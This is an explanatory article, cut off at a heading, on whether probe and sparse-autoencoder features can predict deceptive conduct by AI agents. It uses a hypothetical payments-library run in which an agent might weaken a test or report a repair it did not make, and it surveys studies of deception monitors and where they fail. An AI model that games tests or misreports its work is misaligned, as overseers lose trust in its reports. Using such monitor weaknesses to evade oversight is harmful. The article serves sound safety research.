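# What an internal feature of an AI agent says about its behaviour

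## Features, probes and agents that act over many steps

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them many times, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. Researchers can record these numbers while the model works. Some patterns in them correlate with recognisable things, such as a particular language or a false statement, and researchers name those patterns. Many language models now also work as agents, which run commands, edit files and search the web over many steps with little supervision. The people responsible for an agent would like to use the named patterns to predict what it will do.

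In a hypothetical case, a software company lets an agent repair a payments library over 40 steps. At step 12, the agent has just read the output of a failing test and is writing a short note about what to do next. A probe that the company's safety team has named "deception" gives a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, after staying below 0.2 for the first 11 steps. The engineer on duty can stop the run, read the transcript or let the agent carry on. Her choice depends on what the score means, and it could mean several things. The agent may be writing something false now, or it may go on to file a false report at step 40. It may have weakened the test at step 9, in which case the high score comes late. Or the probe may be responding to text about people who lie, because the library contains a fraud-detection module and the agent has just read 200 lines of it.

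*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, applies probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation to records of agent runs. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic used interpretability tools to find features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in its Mythos Preview model.

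### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model's tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" might start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal once attention brings in information from "baseball" earlier in the sentence.

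Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the work of one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and most of the readings discussed here come from it. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token. A mask keeps attention away from later tokens, so an activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token.

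A mid-sized open model with 32 layers produces 3.2 million activations over a run of 100,000 tokens, and each activation may hold 4,096 numbers. Looking at these numbers one at a time does not help much, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which Zhang and colleagues set out, is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. These directions are nearly at right angles to one another. A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in that space whose strength can be read as one number and which is thought to stand for something. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) finds a large body of evidence for such linear directions, but a concept with an English name may not have one.

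### Two ways to get a feature

A *linear probe* starts from a label. Someone collects texts that have a property and texts that lack it, runs them all through the model, and stores the activation x at one layer and one chosen token of each. To build a probe for truth, for instance, researchers feed in true and false statements and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier computes

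score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector with as many entries as x, and b is a single number. The dot product w·x multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. The sigmoid then maps w·x + b to a number between 0 and 1. At step 12 of the payments run, w·x + b was 2.6, and sigmoid(2.6) is 0.93.

Training adjusts only w and b, while the language model stays frozen. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes for sabotage and deception, uses the standard objective, minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) over the training transcripts. Here s is the raw score before the sigmoid, and y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The penalty is large when s has the wrong sign and close to zero when s has the right sign and a large magnitude. The sigmoid turns s into a number between 0 and 1, which is at best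 the probability that a case is positive, for cases drawn from the same mix as the training set. The designer also has to choose which tokens and layers the probe reads. A probe can take the activation at a single token, often the last, or an average over many, and *Telling FIBS* reads six layers between 30 and 90 per cent of the model's depth.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list as well as it can. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states the two operations as

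f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ can be as simple as one that turns every negative number into zero. Training pulls in two directions at once: it lowers the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², and it keeps the number of active entries small, either through a penalty on their total size or through a rule that keeps only the K largest. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, use that rule with K = 50. Their activations have 4,096 numbers and their list f has 65,536 entries, so fewer than one unit in a thousand is active at any token. The decode equation then amounts to

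x ≈ b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

where d_i, the i-th column of W_dec, is the direction of unit i, and f_i is its strength at this token.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels for deception. Afterwards a person, or another language model, looks at the passages on which a unit responds most strongly and proposes a name for it. People also supply the name for a probe, but they choose it before finding the direction. The training data may also fit more than one name. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the model answers truthfully in every training example, as its task requires, the true answer and the prescribed answer always coincide, so the same probe could equally be called a "truth" probe or a "prescribed answer" probe. Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. The remainder, x − x̂, belongs to no unit, and the model may still use it.

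### Changing a feature, and scoring it

Probes and autoencoders measure a model's activations without changing them. *Steering* changes them by adding a multiple α of a feature's direction d to the activations x while the model runs (x′ = x + αd), usually at every token over some stretch of output. Fang and colleagues note that a large α makes the text repetitive and a small one fails to control it.

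*Ablation* instead removes the feature's contribution, for example by subtracting f_i d_i or by replacing the strength f_i with its average value. If a behaviour disappears when the feature is removed, the model probably depended on the feature in that case. However, either operation can affect more than its target, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seems.

*AUROC* is the usual measure of how well a feature separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two deceptive transcripts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the deceptive transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express AUROC as one minus the average false-positive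 rate when the threshold is set at each positive case's score in turn. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how rare deception is or how much harm a false alarm does. For that reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) holds that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful.

### The agent loop

In Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, agents are "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The *context* is all the text that the model receives at a given moment: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the history so far. The software around the model, its *scaffold*, sends this context to the model and carries out whatever action comes back. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either produces a final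 message or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. In the second case the scaffold executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. With c for the context, a for the action and o for the observation that comes back, step t is

a_t = model(c_t)

o_t = environment(a_t)

c_(t+1) = c_t, followed by a_t, followed by o_t

One pass through these lines is a *step*, and a complete episode is a *run*. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In the first line, the model usually samples its output, so the same context can lead to different actions.

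By step 12 of the payments run, most of what the model reads is its own earlier notes and commands, and the results of those commands. A high score at that point can reflect a sentence the agent wrote at step 5. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the activations at the old tokens stay the same when new text arrives. Later tokens can draw on those activations at step 13 or step 35, until the context window fills up and the scaffold *compacts* the history, replacing it with something shorter. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, continues from a summary and the five files it accessed most recently. After compaction, what the agent represented at step 12 can affect step 35 only through what the shorter history preserves, or through changes the agent had already made to the files.

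Those changes also matter because they affect the agent's later inputs, whereas a classifier that sorts finished documents has no effect on the next document. An agent that edits a test at step 13 changes the test results it will read at step 14, and everything it does afterwards follows from that altered context. Two runs with almost identical activations at step 12 can differ widely by step 20 because one command failed. A reading taken inside the model contains no information about an observation the environment has yet to produce, except what the model can anticipate. If the engineer interrupts the run, she also changes the future that the score was meant to predict.

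The statement that a probe "fires at step 12" is ambiguous, because a step may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own activation and score. Standard sparse autoencoders compute each token's features independently of the features at earlier tokens, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, although each activation draws on all the preceding text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) observes that features for concepts commonly respond at scattered positions across a text. If step 12 has 300 tokens, of which one scores 0.93 and the rest 0.05, the maximum is 0.93 and the mean is about 0.053. A team that uses the maximum would raise an alarm, while a team that uses the mean would see nothing. A low score at the next token also doesn't show that the concept has stopped influencing the agent, since later tokens can still attend to the earlier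 one.

### From a test set to an agent's conduct

Suppose the safety team correctly reports that its probe separates deceptive from honest transcripts with an AUROC of 0.95. This result describes how well the probe's scores rank a particular collection of labelled texts. The team would need different evidence to claim that the agent is deceiving us in a given run, and different evidence again to claim that it will deceive us in steps it has not yet taken, where each action changes what it sees next.

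The labels used to train a probe are a weak point. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that calling an example strategically deceptive means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. A trained reflex or a role assigned by the prompt can get the same label as a deliberate plan. A prompt may even change what the model believes, so that an apparent lie is an honest answer. A probe can therefore reproduce the labels almost perfectly and still have little to do with the behaviour that worries the engineer.

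The texts differ too, because test sets often consist of short passages that researchers chose, whereas an agent's context is long and largely the product of its own actions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, lists long contexts and multi-turn conversations among the settings where activation probes struggle. When a probe recognises deception in a finished transcript, the deception has already happened, but at step 12 of a run there may be none yet. A model can also represent a lie because it is reading about one, or considering one that it will not tell. On the payments run, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can return the right score for the activation at step 12, and the agent can still go on to repair the library and report its work honestly.

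## Writing the claim so that it can be tested

On the payments run, the safety team calls its probe "deception", and the engineer has a score of 0.93 to act on. She cannot tell from the name which claim the team is making. "Feature F means behaviour B" can stand for any of these:

- F tracks something in the input that tends to accompany B.
- F detects B in text that the agent has already written.
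- F predicts that B will occur within a certain number of steps.
- Changing F changes how often B occurs.
- F stands for B, rather than for a broader property or a rival one that often occurs alongside it.

A team can be right about any one of these and wrong about the next, so each needs its own evidence.

### What each claim needs

Tracking is the weakest claim, since it requires only that the score and some property of the text vary together on texts outside the probe's training data. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how neuroscience, computer science and philosophy use the word "representation", calls this the level of information. At this level, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A probe that merely responds to the payments library's fraud-detection module also tracks a property of the text.

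To claim that the score detects B, the team has to label individual steps where the agent did B, and similar steps where the text mentions B but the agent does nothing wrong. If the score separates the two groups, it detects B in finished text. It may still fail to predict B one step earlier, because the agent has not yet written the words the score responds to.

A claim about prediction therefore needs scores from before B began, and it has to name the step at which they were taken. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an agent will eventually fail its task. For one small model on simulated shopping tasks, the AUROC was 0.591 at the first round of interaction and 0.896 at the third. Saying only that "the probe predicts failure" would not distinguish these results. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the model has a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*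 (2026) notes that when researchers can read future events from a model's activations, the information may reflect anticipation, or it may help the model with the text it is producing now.

A causal claim requires changing something inside the model, which nobody has done so far. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions about association, about intervention, and about what would have happened in a single case. For example, if the activations at some layer predict whether a model refuses a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. That result still does not identify a unique refusal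 mechanism, or show that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The engineer would probably most like to know about her single case, and whether this agent would have reported honestly if the feature had been low at step 12. Joshi and colleagues regard claims about what would have happened in a single case as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

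A feature that can be read from a model's activations may have little influence on its behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a truth probe on a model that they had instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped it in 6 per cent of cases, and ablating random features in 1 per cent. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar result in a Gemma model. The model's activations showed whether the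 prompt presented an earlier outcome as realised, but pushing the model along that direction did not reliably change its choices about risk. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), features selected by how well they match the input are also relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant to the concept.

A feature that both predicts B and changes it may still have the wrong name. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that accuracy cannot settle the matter. Let T be the target property and N a nuisance property that often accompanies it, each either 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

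s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

The score s₂ is at least 1 in every positive case and at most α in every negative case. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when N changes and T stays the same. Klein then trained probes to detect a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service, using reviews in which the opinions of service and food agreed nine times in ten. For one of the two models, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" scores of the probes with close to the best accuracy by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between the two service classes.

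Evidence for the name has to compare B with its rivals. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes one such test, which checks whether a measure predicts outcomes related to its own construct better than outcomes related to a neighbouring one. A tool for depression, for example, should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety. A "deception" probe should likewise predict false reports better than it predicts failed repairs. The method gives no principled threshold for how much better the prediction must be.

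The claim must also allow for the feature to be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they correlate with it, the model uses that information, and they can misrepresent it. If the safety team explains away every false alarm by saying that the agent must have been considering deception, no reading can count as a mistake and the claim becomes untestable. One experiment will rarely test all three criteria. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) observes that few studies in that field provide evidence on every dimension of representation, and that strong evidence comes from combining them.

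### A template for the claim

For prediction, the team can write its claim as one sentence with blanks:

*When the readout reaches θ at step t of a run from population D, under scaffold S, behaviour B begins within the next k steps in p per cent of cases, against q per cent when the readout is below θ.*

| Blank | Possible entry for the payments probe |
|---|---|
| Readout | Linear probe at layer 20, highest token score in the step |
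| Threshold θ | 0.9 |
| Behaviour B | The agent weakens a test, or reports a repair that it did not make |
| Horizon k | 10 steps |
| Population D | Repair tasks in the company's own code, at steps where B has not begun |
| Scaffold S | Shell and file editor, permission to edit tests, automatic compaction |

Each of these entries can change the result, even those that look minor. At step 12, for example, using the highest token score gives a different result from using the average. Without a horizon, an engineer who sees nothing happen for 20 steps can't tell whether the prediction has failed.

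The population matters because runs differ in many ways besides the feature. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied collections of runs in which the same agent attempts the same task several times, in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. In their opening example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, using no information about the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.500, because all ten attempts get the same score.

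The pattern also holds across about 80,000 runs, where a predictor based only on how often the same model failed the same task reached 0.945 overall. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task, linear probes that read the activations of two open models within the first ten turns averaged 0.509 and 0.513. The claim "this feature predicts failure" may therefore be true of a mixed benchmark but almost useless for deciding whether to stop a particular run. These results concern failure rather than deception, and they do not rule out a modest signal. In one collection, predictors that used the agent's visible behaviour improved from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

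The step t must also be one that a monitor can identify while the agent is still working. The end of a run's first quarter doesn't meet this requirement, because it can't be located until the run is over. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published predictor that reads the first quarter of each run, and it reached an AUROC of 0.630. The AUROC fell to 0.566 when they stopped the predictor at a fixed turn instead, after a similar amount of text. The final length of the run alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614.

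Elapsed time can similarly make a probe look more informative than it is. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) reports a probe that predicts a quantity that falls quickly over the actions after an agent makes a plan. The probe accounted for 85 per cent of the variance on unseen tasks, but a baseline that used only the number of actions that had passed accounted for 58 per cent. A claim about an agent should therefore include the figure for the simplest rival predictor.

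### Predictive, causal and deployment meaning

Let s_t be the score at step t. The *predictive meaning* of the feature is the probability

P(B within k steps | s_t ≥ θ, D)

where the vertical bar stands for "given". The number to compare it with is

P(B within k steps | s_t < θ, D).

If the two are equal, an alarm carries no information about B in that population, even if both are high. For a claim about the future, step t has to come before the *decisive step*, the first step at which an outside observer could see B. Otherwise the formula counts behaviour that has already happened.

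The *causal meaning* is a difference between two values that an experimenter imposes:

P(B within k steps | do(F = f₁), D) − P(B within k steps | do(F = f₀), D)

Here do(F = f₁) means that the experimenter sets the feature to f₁ while the model runs and lets the rest of the computation proceed from that value. The claim should include both values and the tokens at which the experimenter sets them.

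A feature can predict a behaviour without causing it. Suppose that a failing test raises the feature and also makes agents more likely to weaken tests. Runs where the feature is high will then contain more weakened tests. But ablating the feature leaves the failing test in the context, so the agent may weaken tests as often as before. A feature can also cause a behaviour without helping to predict it. Forcing up a feature that is almost never active in ordinary runs may produce false reports, even though the feature doesn't help predict the false reports that occur in those runs.

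*Deployment meaning* is the predictive meaning when D is the work the agent actually receives and the scaffold is the one the company uses. It can change even if the model and the probe stay the same. If the company withdraws the agent's permission to edit tests, the probability that the agent will weaken a test falls to zero, but the score at step 12 may still be 0.93.

### A thousand invented runs

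Suppose the safety team records 1,000 runs, notes whether the feature ever reached θ, and checks each run for B.

| | B occurs | B does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Feature does not fire | 30 | 850 | 880 |

B occurs in 50 per cent of the runs where the feature fires and in 3.4 per cent of the others. The feature firing appears to raise the chance of B almost fifteenfold.

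The team then checks when B began. In 50 of the 60 runs, B had begun before the feature fired, so the feature detected B rather than predicting it. Those alarms may still be useful, since an engineer can undo a weakened test. In the remaining 70 flagged runs, B had not begun when the feature fired. B followed in 10 of these, or 14 per cent. This figure is rough because there are so few runs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 8 to 24 per cent.

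Fourteen per cent is still about four times 3.4 per cent, but the comparison is not quite fair. The team counts a flagged run only from the step of its alarm, but counts an unflagged run over its whole length because it has no alarm. It would be better to compare each flagged run with unflagged runs from the same step onward. Setting a horizon lowers the 14 per cent further. If only 6 of the 10 runs reach B within ten steps of the alarm, the predictive meaning at k = 10 is 6 in 70, or 9 per cent.

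The type of task could account for the rest. Suppose that all 70 flagged runs began with a failing test, as did 140 of the 880 unflagged runs. Suppose also that B occurs in 20 of those 140 runs and in 10 of the other 740. Among runs that began with a failing test, B then occurs in 14 per cent of both the flagged runs (10 of 70) and the unflagged runs (20 of 140). The alarm would not help someone who already knew the type of task to predict B.

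### What the score adds, and for whom

The value of a score therefore depends on what the person reading it already has. Take the extreme case of an observer who knows the model's weights and the full history of the run up to step t, h_t. The score is a function of that history, so she could compute it herself, and

P(B | h_t, s_t) = P(B | h_t).

She would gain nothing from it, because computing on data cannot add information about anything else. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used it to prove that the activations of BERT, an early language model, cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does.

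No engineer is in that position. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the classical sense the messages contain the opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power would reveal them. For anyone with less, decryption makes all the difference. Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that an observer can use:

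I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any method in V achieves when predicting Y from X. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the true outcome. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the method predicts Y without X. In the payments case, Y is whether B occurs within k steps, X is the score, and V is the set of methods the engineer can use in the minute or two before she has to decide.

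Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this idea into a procedure that also takes account of what the observer knows. They train one predictor on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the activations, and subtract:

gain = performance(baseline + activations) − performance(baseline)

The same subtraction works for a single score. When the baseline is the type of task, the alarm in the thousand runs has zero gain in predicting whether B is still to come.

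A more demanding baseline is a second language model that reads the transcript. *Telling FIBS* describes the comparisons so far as mixed. In some studies, probes matched or beat text-only monitors, for instance at catching models that lie in response to unsafe requests. In another, however, access to a model's internals did not help an agent audit models for misalignment.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that use activations from the original run with monitors that use the same model's activations on an altered replay. The monitors had to tell whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint, or because of an instruction planted in a tool's output. For the altered replays, the researchers paraphrased the text, packed it into one message or added a system prompt. Monitors using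 the original activations did better throughout, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best replay. Their advantage was larger where a paraphrase was enough to change the model's behaviour. Every replay still went through the same model, so the small margin does not show that someone reading only the text would do as well. Replaying the exact tokens worked almost as well as saving the live activations, as expected if the token history determines the activations.

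The expense of rerunning a model also limits an observer. Someone who has the model can estimate its future behaviour by running it repeatedly. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) created training data this way, running a reasoning model ten times on each prompt and recording how often it repeated an answer. They used the data to train a forecaster that estimates this frequency from a single transcript. The forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same transcripts, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. Enough reruns would make the forecaster unnecessary, but few companies could afford to rerun every request ten times, and each rerun of an agent would also need a fresh copy of its files and tools.

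### The evidence profile

The *evidence profile*, proposed in August 2026, is a standard form for recording what a team has established about a feature. It has three headings. Under signal quality, the team records how reliably the feature separates cases with the behaviour from cases without it, using measures such as AUROC and false-positive rate. Under causal validation, it records whether ablating the feature removes the behaviour and whether steering with the feature produces it. Under specificity, which concerns the feature's name, it records whether steering leaves the model's unrelated abilities intact and whether another description fits the activations equally well. The strongest claim the team may make depends on which headings it has filled in.

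The author's main example is a feature that researchers have named "malicious cyber planning". It has a high AUROC, and steering and ablation both work. The author would not build a safety monitor on it, because someone might later find that it also responds to compiler optimisation, legitimate research on software vulnerabilities, and capture-the-flag contests, in which people hack practice systems for sport. The original experiments would remain valid, but the feature might stand for long technical reasoning in general. In a sample profile, a feature with an AUROC of 0.96 passes both causal tests but gets only "partial" for specificity, because nobody has tested it against rival descriptions.

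The proposal is right to treat the name as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, because researchers may be tempted to stop testing once steering succeeds. It acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure whether a feature is specific to one behaviour, that researchers may interpret the same evidence differently, and that finite datasets don't establish how the feature responds to unfamiliar behaviour. It also doesn't claim that the three headings are complete.

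The profile is inadequate for agents because it has no place to record timing. It also treats a high AUROC as grounds for saying that a feature predicts the observed behaviour, when the feature may only be detecting behaviour that has already begun. In the thousand invented runs, with the alarm scored as 0 or 1, the AUROC is 0.80, but it drops to 0.59 without the 50 runs in which B had begun before the alarm. A team could, in good faith, enter 0.80 under signal quality for a monitor that is supposed to stop agents before they act.

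Causal results also need to state a horizon. Steering that changes the agent's next message at step 12 may have no effect on the report it files at step 40, or it may have a large effect because the agent edited a different file along the way. Whether the behaviour is harmful can also depend on the scaffold. A plan to break into a server is the assigned task when the agent is working in an isolated practice system, but an attack when the same agent is connected to a company's network. The profile could include these details if the template's blanks were filled in for each entry, so that an AUROC of 0.96 for "malicious cyber planning" was reported with how far ahead, at which steps, and with which tools it was measured.

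## Collecting activations and deciding what counts as the behaviour

To fill in the template, the safety team needs activations from many runs, each labelled for whether behaviour B occurred. The team must choose which model to read activations from, where in it to read them, and how to assign the labels. These choices limit what the team can conclude from the probe, however high its AUROC.

### The acting model and the reading model

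The *acting model* is the model that took the actions. The safety team can save its activations while the model repairs the payments library, or recompute them afterwards from exactly the same tokens. A *reading model* receives the finished transcript and computes its own activations. Researchers use a reading model when, for example, the acting model runs on its maker's servers and returns only text. *AgentDecept* replays its recorded runs through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

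*REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reading models to study runs by GPT-5.6-sol, a closed OpenAI model. GPT-5.6-sol made four attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and at each of a set of exam questions that allowed tool use. Du and colleagues then replayed the text through three smaller open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-OSS-20B. During a replay, the reading model receives each recorded token in turn and computes its activations, without choosing any words itself. For each round of interaction, Du and colleagues measured how far and in what direction the activation moved between the end of one response and the point just before the next, after a tool's output had come in.

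Whether two consecutive movements pointed the same way varied across runs similarly in all three open models, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 on the command-line tasks after adjusting for differences between tasks. The size of the movements varied much less similarly across the models.

All three models processed the same text, which alone could have produced the shared pattern, so this agreement is not evidence about GPT-5.6-sol's activations. Du and colleagues do not claim that it is, since they aimed to steer the open models. They compared matching moments from successful and failed runs, and derived a steering direction for each open model from the difference. Adding that direction before each response raised the share of command-line tasks that Qwen completed from 33.7 to 39.3 per cent, and the other two models also improved. The recorded runs came from the same collection of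 tasks as the evaluation, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to new tasks.

Any reading model's activations depend only on the transcript, so two runs with the same transcript give the same activations, whatever happened inside the agents that produced them. An honest agent and one trained to sabotage repairs might write identical transcripts up to step 12. Their own activations could differ at that point, but the reading model's would be the same for both. The transcript may also leave out some of what the acting model had in its context, such as reasoning that the provider hides from customers. A high score from a reading model therefore supports the claim that the transcript resembles those of deceptive runs, but not the claim that the agent was in a deceptive state at step 12.

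A claim about text may need only a reading model. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests whether a response goes beyond the source passages it is supposed to rely on. A reading model processes the passages, the question and the response, and a linear probe reads its activations. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 across four reading models, on responses from six text generators. Asking the same reading models directly whether the response was unsupported gave AUROCs at least 0.166 lower. An earlier paper, *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), used the same setup and read the activation at the response's final full stop. Neither method needs the generator's activations, because whether a passage supports a sentence depends only on the two texts.

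A team might also train its probe on the acting model's activations but use transcripts that another model wrote. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models process their own writing differently. Each of five chat models predicted the next token more confidently when the preceding response was its own than when another model had written it. They then kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced the model's turns with another model's. The directions that tracked the model's uncertainty and its surprise at the latest token were nearly at right angles to those for its own text. Directions for deception may behave differently, but this result is a reason to test a probe on the agent's own runs.

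Using web text instead of the model's own writing may make little difference in practice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text in part of their training data with reasoning that the other model wrote raised their score from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance.

Even with the right model, the team has to reproduce the original prompt exactly. Sinha's *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) studied agents that read emails and calendar entries containing an attacker's instructions. Sinha marks every activation according to whether it came from the exact text the model received or from a prompt rebuilt from saved records. Some early prompts included the proposed tool call and the state of the attack, which inflated the results until Sinha removed them. The safety team could make the same mistake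 by rebuilding step 12 from a log that already lists the changed files. Numerical precision also matters. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded a reading model at a different precision from the one used in training, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Layer, token and average

The usual way to choose a layer is to try several on the training data and keep the best. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) chose layer 31 of an 80-layer Llama model this way. Choosing on the test data instead makes the reported AUROC somewhat too high. A negative result from one layer is also hard to interpret, because information that a probe cannot find at layer 20 may be available at layer 12. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice by giving its detector every layer of the agent's model at once, so the detector's score alone does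 not show which layer carried the signal.

The choice of token determines how much of the agent's behaviour the activation can already reflect. Du and colleagues read activations at several positions in each round. The last token before a response comes after the tool's output but before any of the response. At the first word of the response, the activation already reflects that word. Suppose the note at step 12 of the payments run begins "Skipping". A probe that reads this token may be detecting the agent's announcement, but a probe that reads the previous token cannot be. Position within the response also matters. In 147 of the 148 layers that Du and colleagues examined on the command-line tasks, the shift caused by a tool's output was weaker at the end of the response than at the start.

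Most behaviours take many tokens, so the team also has to *pool* them, that is, reduce many activations or scores to one.

| Pooling rule | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Last token only | A signal from earlier in the step that this position no longer carries |
| Mean over tokens | A brief signal in a long step |
| Highest token score | Whether one token scored high or a hundred did |
| Highest average over a sliding window | A signal much shorter than the window |
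| Weighted average with learned weights | A signal at tokens that mattered little in the training data |

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling activations across positions. Each activation compresses the earlier text, so combining several can recover information that no single one retains. Pooling is harder over long contexts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes with learned weights raised too many alarms on long inputs. Its alternative keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of the probe's components, so that harmless text cannot dilute a short harmful passage.

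A team should use the same rule for choosing tokens when it fits a direction and when it scores texts with that direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token. Scoring texts by their highest-scoring token instead of the last one lowered the AUROC in every comparison. The study didn't fit a direction to all the tokens, so this doesn't show that using the highest score is a bad rule.

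The names of the rules can also mislead. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses "max" for the highest token score. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), "max" combines the activations before the probe scores them. If the rule takes the largest value of each entry separately, the resulting vector may be one that the model never computed at any token. Averages cause less trouble, because for a linear probe

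w·mean(x) + b = mean(w·x + b).

Scoring each token and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then scoring, unless the team applies the sigmoid before averaging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token first, so a person can look at the individual scores.

An average over a whole run loses still more. Li and colleagues average the activations h within each step and then across steps:

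g = (1/n) Σ_s (1/m_s) Σ_r h_(s,r)

Here n is the number of steps, m_s is the number of tokens the agent wrote in step s, and r indexes those tokens. Every step has equal weight, so a token in a 20-token step counts fifteen times as much as one in a 300-token step. The order of the steps doesn't affect the average. If the payments probe had a raw score of −2 at each of the first 11 steps and 2.6 at step 12, the average would be −1.6, which the sigmoid turns into 0.17, and the engineer would see no alarm.

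### Labelling the steps

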